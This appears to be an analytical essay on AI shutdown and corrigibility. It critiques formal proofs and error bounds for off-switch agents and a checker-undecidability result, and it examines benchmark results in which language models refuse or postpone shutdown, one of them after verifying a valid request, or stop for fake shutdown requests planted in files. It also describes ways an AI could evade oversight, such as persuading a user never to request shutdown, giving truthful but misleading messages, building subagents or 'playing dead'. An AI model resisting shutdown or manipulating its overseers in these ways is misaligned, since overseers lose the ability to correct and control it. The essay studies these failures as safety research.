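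The human's answer can only affect the terms that the proof already sets to their worst values, so the AI waits whatever the overseer's policy is. Nayebi claims this for any "p-rational" human, meaning one who chooses the better option with probability p, but the proof also works for a human who answers at random or always picks the worse option.

In the original off-switch game, by contrast, the AI waits only if it expects the human's answer to be useful. Garber and colleagues (2025), whom Nayebi cites, study a version in which each side sees only part of the situation. Giving the human more information, or the AI less, can make the AI less inclined to wait. Nayebi's AI doesn't have this problem because it is rewarded for waiting no matter how useful the answer is.

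But someone has to answer each time, and the AI can influence their answer. Among the true messages with the least impact, it chooses the one with the highest expected task utility, given how the human responds. Suppose a plan works nine times out of ten, and the AI can see that it will fail today. If the task term rewards the AI for going ahead anyway, it can truthfully say that the plan usually works. The workshop version relies on the low-impact term to block true but misleading statements, at least where they would lead to irreversible outcomes. Whether the term blocks them depends on which quantities are on the list.

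In the workshop version, Nayebi adds a quantity that he describes as penalising the AI for any rise or fall it causes in the probability that someone presses "off". But the formula takes the *maximum* of this probability over everything that people and the rest of the environment might do, so it measures whether somebody could still turn the AI off. A chatbot that persuades its user never to ask for shutdown leaves this maximum unchanged.

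Using the human's actual policy instead of the maximum would catch that chatbot. But it would also penalise an AI for explaining its logs to an overseer who then asks for a shutdown. That AI could avoid the penalty by saying nothing, since an empty message counts as truthful.

### Learning errors

A real AI would have to learn the five utilities, and it wouldn't maximise them perfectly. Let ε_model be the largest error in the learned total for any history, and let ε_ctrl be the amount by which the AI's expected score falls short of the best possible. Nayebi counts it as a failure if the AI acts without waiting, shuts itself off, lies or incurs an impact penalty. In a single round (Theorem 2),

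P(failure) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model),

where the Δs are safety margins that depend on the weights. With the weights above, the margins are 1, 5 and ½, so the first factor is 3.2. To keep the probability of failure below 1%, the combined error has to be below about 0.003, on a scale where total scores run from −29 to 17.

Nayebi's abstract describes learning each utility to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a stronger guarantee because ε_model is the largest error over all histories. A learned utility function can be accurate on average but badly wrong in a rare situation where an overseer may need to intervene.

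Nayebi's guarantee of benefit still requires vigilance and caution. With both, the human's expected task utility in one round is at least −B times the probability of failure, or about −0.01 in the example. Without vigilance there is no such guarantee, as his independence result shows.

Over many rounds, the guarantee (Theorem 3) becomes very weak. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ per round, and each safety margin must exceed 2B_max·γ/(1−γ), where B_max is the largest possible reward per round. This requires γ to be below 1/9, because the third margin is at most α₄, and B_max is more than 4α₄ since three of the other weights are larger than α₄. Nayebi gives a looser bound, saying that suitable weights exist if γ is below 1/3 at best, and that otherwise one has to clip the rewards.

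An agent with γ = 1/9 gives little weight to later rounds, so it can make serious mistakes in them with almost no effect on its total score. The bound accounts for this by multiplying the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. For ten rounds at γ = 1/9, the multiplier is about 436 million, and a smaller γ makes it larger. Without clipping, the bound is useless for ten rounds unless the errors are extremely small.

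The guarantee of benefit over many rounds is weaker still. Nayebi notes that his condition on the error is meaningful only if the task utility is at least B in every safe history. Since B is also the maximum, the utility would have to equal B in every safe history, and the permitted error would then be zero.

The theorem also covers only one overseer at a time, because it measures the AI's shortfall with the overseer it actually has. The AI that would build an unstoppable subagent after ten steps, but whose overseer always turns it off at step 5, can have the best possible score and a failure probability of 0. The theorem would cover every overseer only if the AI were close to optimal with each of them.

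In the workshop version, Nayebi proposes using his results as a guide to what developers should try to measure, not as a ready-made solution for current language models.

### Settings close to a safe one

Even if nobody can guarantee good behaviour with every overseer, it might be possible to guarantee it with overseers similar to those the AI has already met. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* contains a theorem of roughly this kind. The agent moves between states, some of which are "safe", such as having shut down, and it can't leave a safe state after entering it. A setting is (N, ε)-safe if every policy whose value is within ε of the best possible reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average.

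By Theorem 5.7, every (N, ε)-safe setting has some distance δ such that any other setting closer than δ is (N+1, ε/2)-safe. This holds only if no unsafe state in the new setting is within √δ of a safe one. The distance between two settings depends on the worst match between their states, in both rewards and what happens next.

The overseer is part of the setting, so one can read this as a theorem about replacing the overseer. If all near-optimal agents soon shut down with one overseer, they also do so with any sufficiently similar overseer. But an overseer who never asks for shutdown may be very far from one who always does. The paper warns that δ may be extremely small, in which case the theorem may not cover any change of overseer that matters in practice.

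The condition about isolated safe states is necessary. Suppose the new setting replaces the shutdown state with one that is almost identical, except that the agent has a tiny chance of leaving it at each step. Near-optimal agents then go to this state and "play dead" without ever really shutting down. The paper proves that this can happen however small the change is.

Safety in this sense is also a weak requirement. Any setting meets it if every action has a 1/N chance of accidentally shutting the agent down, and an agent may resist shutdown for a while first. For language models, the paper separately limits how fast the probability of shutting down can fall as the model's inputs move away from those in testing. This result doesn't assume near-optimal behaviour.

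### What a checker can decide

Nayebi also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate his conditions for corrigibility (Proposition 4). For any computer program, one can build an agent that runs the program, does nothing else while it is running, and misbehaves if the program ever finishes. A procedure that could always determine whether such agents will misbehave could also determine whether any program will finish. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can draw on oversight schemes such as debates between AIs.

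The result rules out a checker that works for every agent, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, we can easily prove that an agent whose program contains only the command "stop" never misbehaves. However, Nayebi is worried about agents that an attacker has modified, which could contain any program.

Limiting the check to a fixed number of steps avoids the halting problem, and Nayebi argues that it can then be fast (Proposition 5). The checker simulates the agent many times, estimates how often it misbehaves, and answers "safe" if the estimate is below 1/4. (He adds random noise to each result for privacy, so that the check needn't reveal the model's weights or users' data.)

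He defines a safe agent as one that misbehaves with probability 0 within those steps, but this test can't establish that the probability is 0. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would nearly always pass. A lower threshold would catch more unsafe agents, but no number of random simulations can distinguish a failure rate of zero from a small enough one. For a finite model, one could check every possible run instead, but the number of runs can grow exponentially with the number of steps.

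### Three hundred trials without a failure

The same limit applies to experiments on a real AI. Suppose an AI complies with a shutdown request in all of 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure.

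This limit holds only for the mixture of overseers and situations in the trials. An AI that resists shutdown in one out of a thousand situations has about a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of passing all 300 trials, but it can defeat an overseer who requests shutdown only in those situations.

If the AI can't observe the overseer's policy and there is only one request, testers don't have to sample overseers. They can request shutdown in every trial, and the failure rate they find is the highest that any overseer would face in the same mix of situations.

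With several chances to ask, they have to test a first request at each step separately. An overseer who chooses the moment by watching the AI could face a failure rate as high as the sum of the rates for the individual steps. To limit the total to 1% over ten steps, it is enough to limit each step's rate to 0.1%. Doing this with 95% confidence overall takes about 5,300 trials without a failure at each step, or 53,000 altogether. (This again assumes that the AI learns about its overseer only through the requests, and that shutdown is final.)

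### Shutdown tests on language models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test close to this design. It cuts off a recording of an AI agent at work, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to continue. The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request comes from its authorised operator. The study covers seven models and 50 tasks from each of three collections, with six wordings of the request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

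Inserting a shutdown request is much like do(H=0), since the request arrives whether or not anyone had a reason to make it, and everything before it stays the same. The results therefore measure only whether the agent obeys, not whether real overseers would request shutdown when they need to or whether shutting down would cause harm.

Even obedience is tested only partially. The recording may come from a different agent, in which case the model under test didn't make the earlier decisions, D1, and had no chance to build a subagent or disable a switch. The model also passes by choosing to stop, which is a decision at D2, but obedience requires that shutdown actually occur.

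The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (a set of software bugs to fix), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). On SWE-chat, four of the seven models complied in all 3,000 of their tests.

Biyani and colleagues also ran the first two collections without an authorised operator or any way to check the request, with 300 tests per model in each collection. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each model didn't comply. The last column covers 32 fake shutdown requests hidden in files and other data that the model read during a task. In these tests, stopping was the mistake.

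| Model | SWE-bench, with check | SWE-bench, no check | Terminal-Bench, with check | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
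| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

Grok 4.6 had no failures in 300 trials on SWE-bench with no check. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0.0 to 0.0 for this result, but only because its method resamples the observed tasks, none of which contained a failure. The trials also aren't independent, since they consist of six requests for each of 50 tasks. If the model always responded to all six in the same way, the 300 trials would be equivalent to 50 independent ones, and the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 6% instead of 1%. On Terminal-Bench, the model failed 7.3% of the time with the same six requests.

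How often a model complies also depends on when and how the overseer asks. On Terminal-Bench with the signature check, Qwen failed to comply in 21.6% of tests when the request came near the start of the recording and 2.9% when it came near the end. DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench instead rose from 1.6% near the start to 6.1% near the end. On SWE-chat, Qwen failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop, three times its average there. Failures may therefore be far more frequent than average when an overseer makes a plain request or asks at a bad moment.

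Some failures look like confusion about who was asking. On Terminal-Bench, a model called the request suspicious in 38.6% of failures, although few of these responses used the signature check. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of failures came after the model had checked the signature and found it valid, which makes them harder to excuse. In one test, Kimi K3 verified a request and still postponed the shutdown because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

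The maths experiment by Schlatter and colleagues came closer to testing the shutdown event, because it measured whether the models kept answering. Its high rates of resistance aren't directly comparable with the much lower rates that Biyani and colleagues found, because the models, the instructions and the opportunities to avoid shutdown all differed.

The definition of obedience leaves whoever applies it to decide whether H includes fake shutdown requests. If H is any text that asks for shutdown, Gemini was fairly obedient when it stopped for 26 fake requests, and Qwen was disobedient when it ignored all 32. If H is only what the real overseer asks, Qwen was correct to ignore them, and Gemini's shutdowns were unnecessary. Obedience doesn't forbid unnecessary shutdowns, so even a model that stopped whenever it saw the word "shutdown" would count as obedient.
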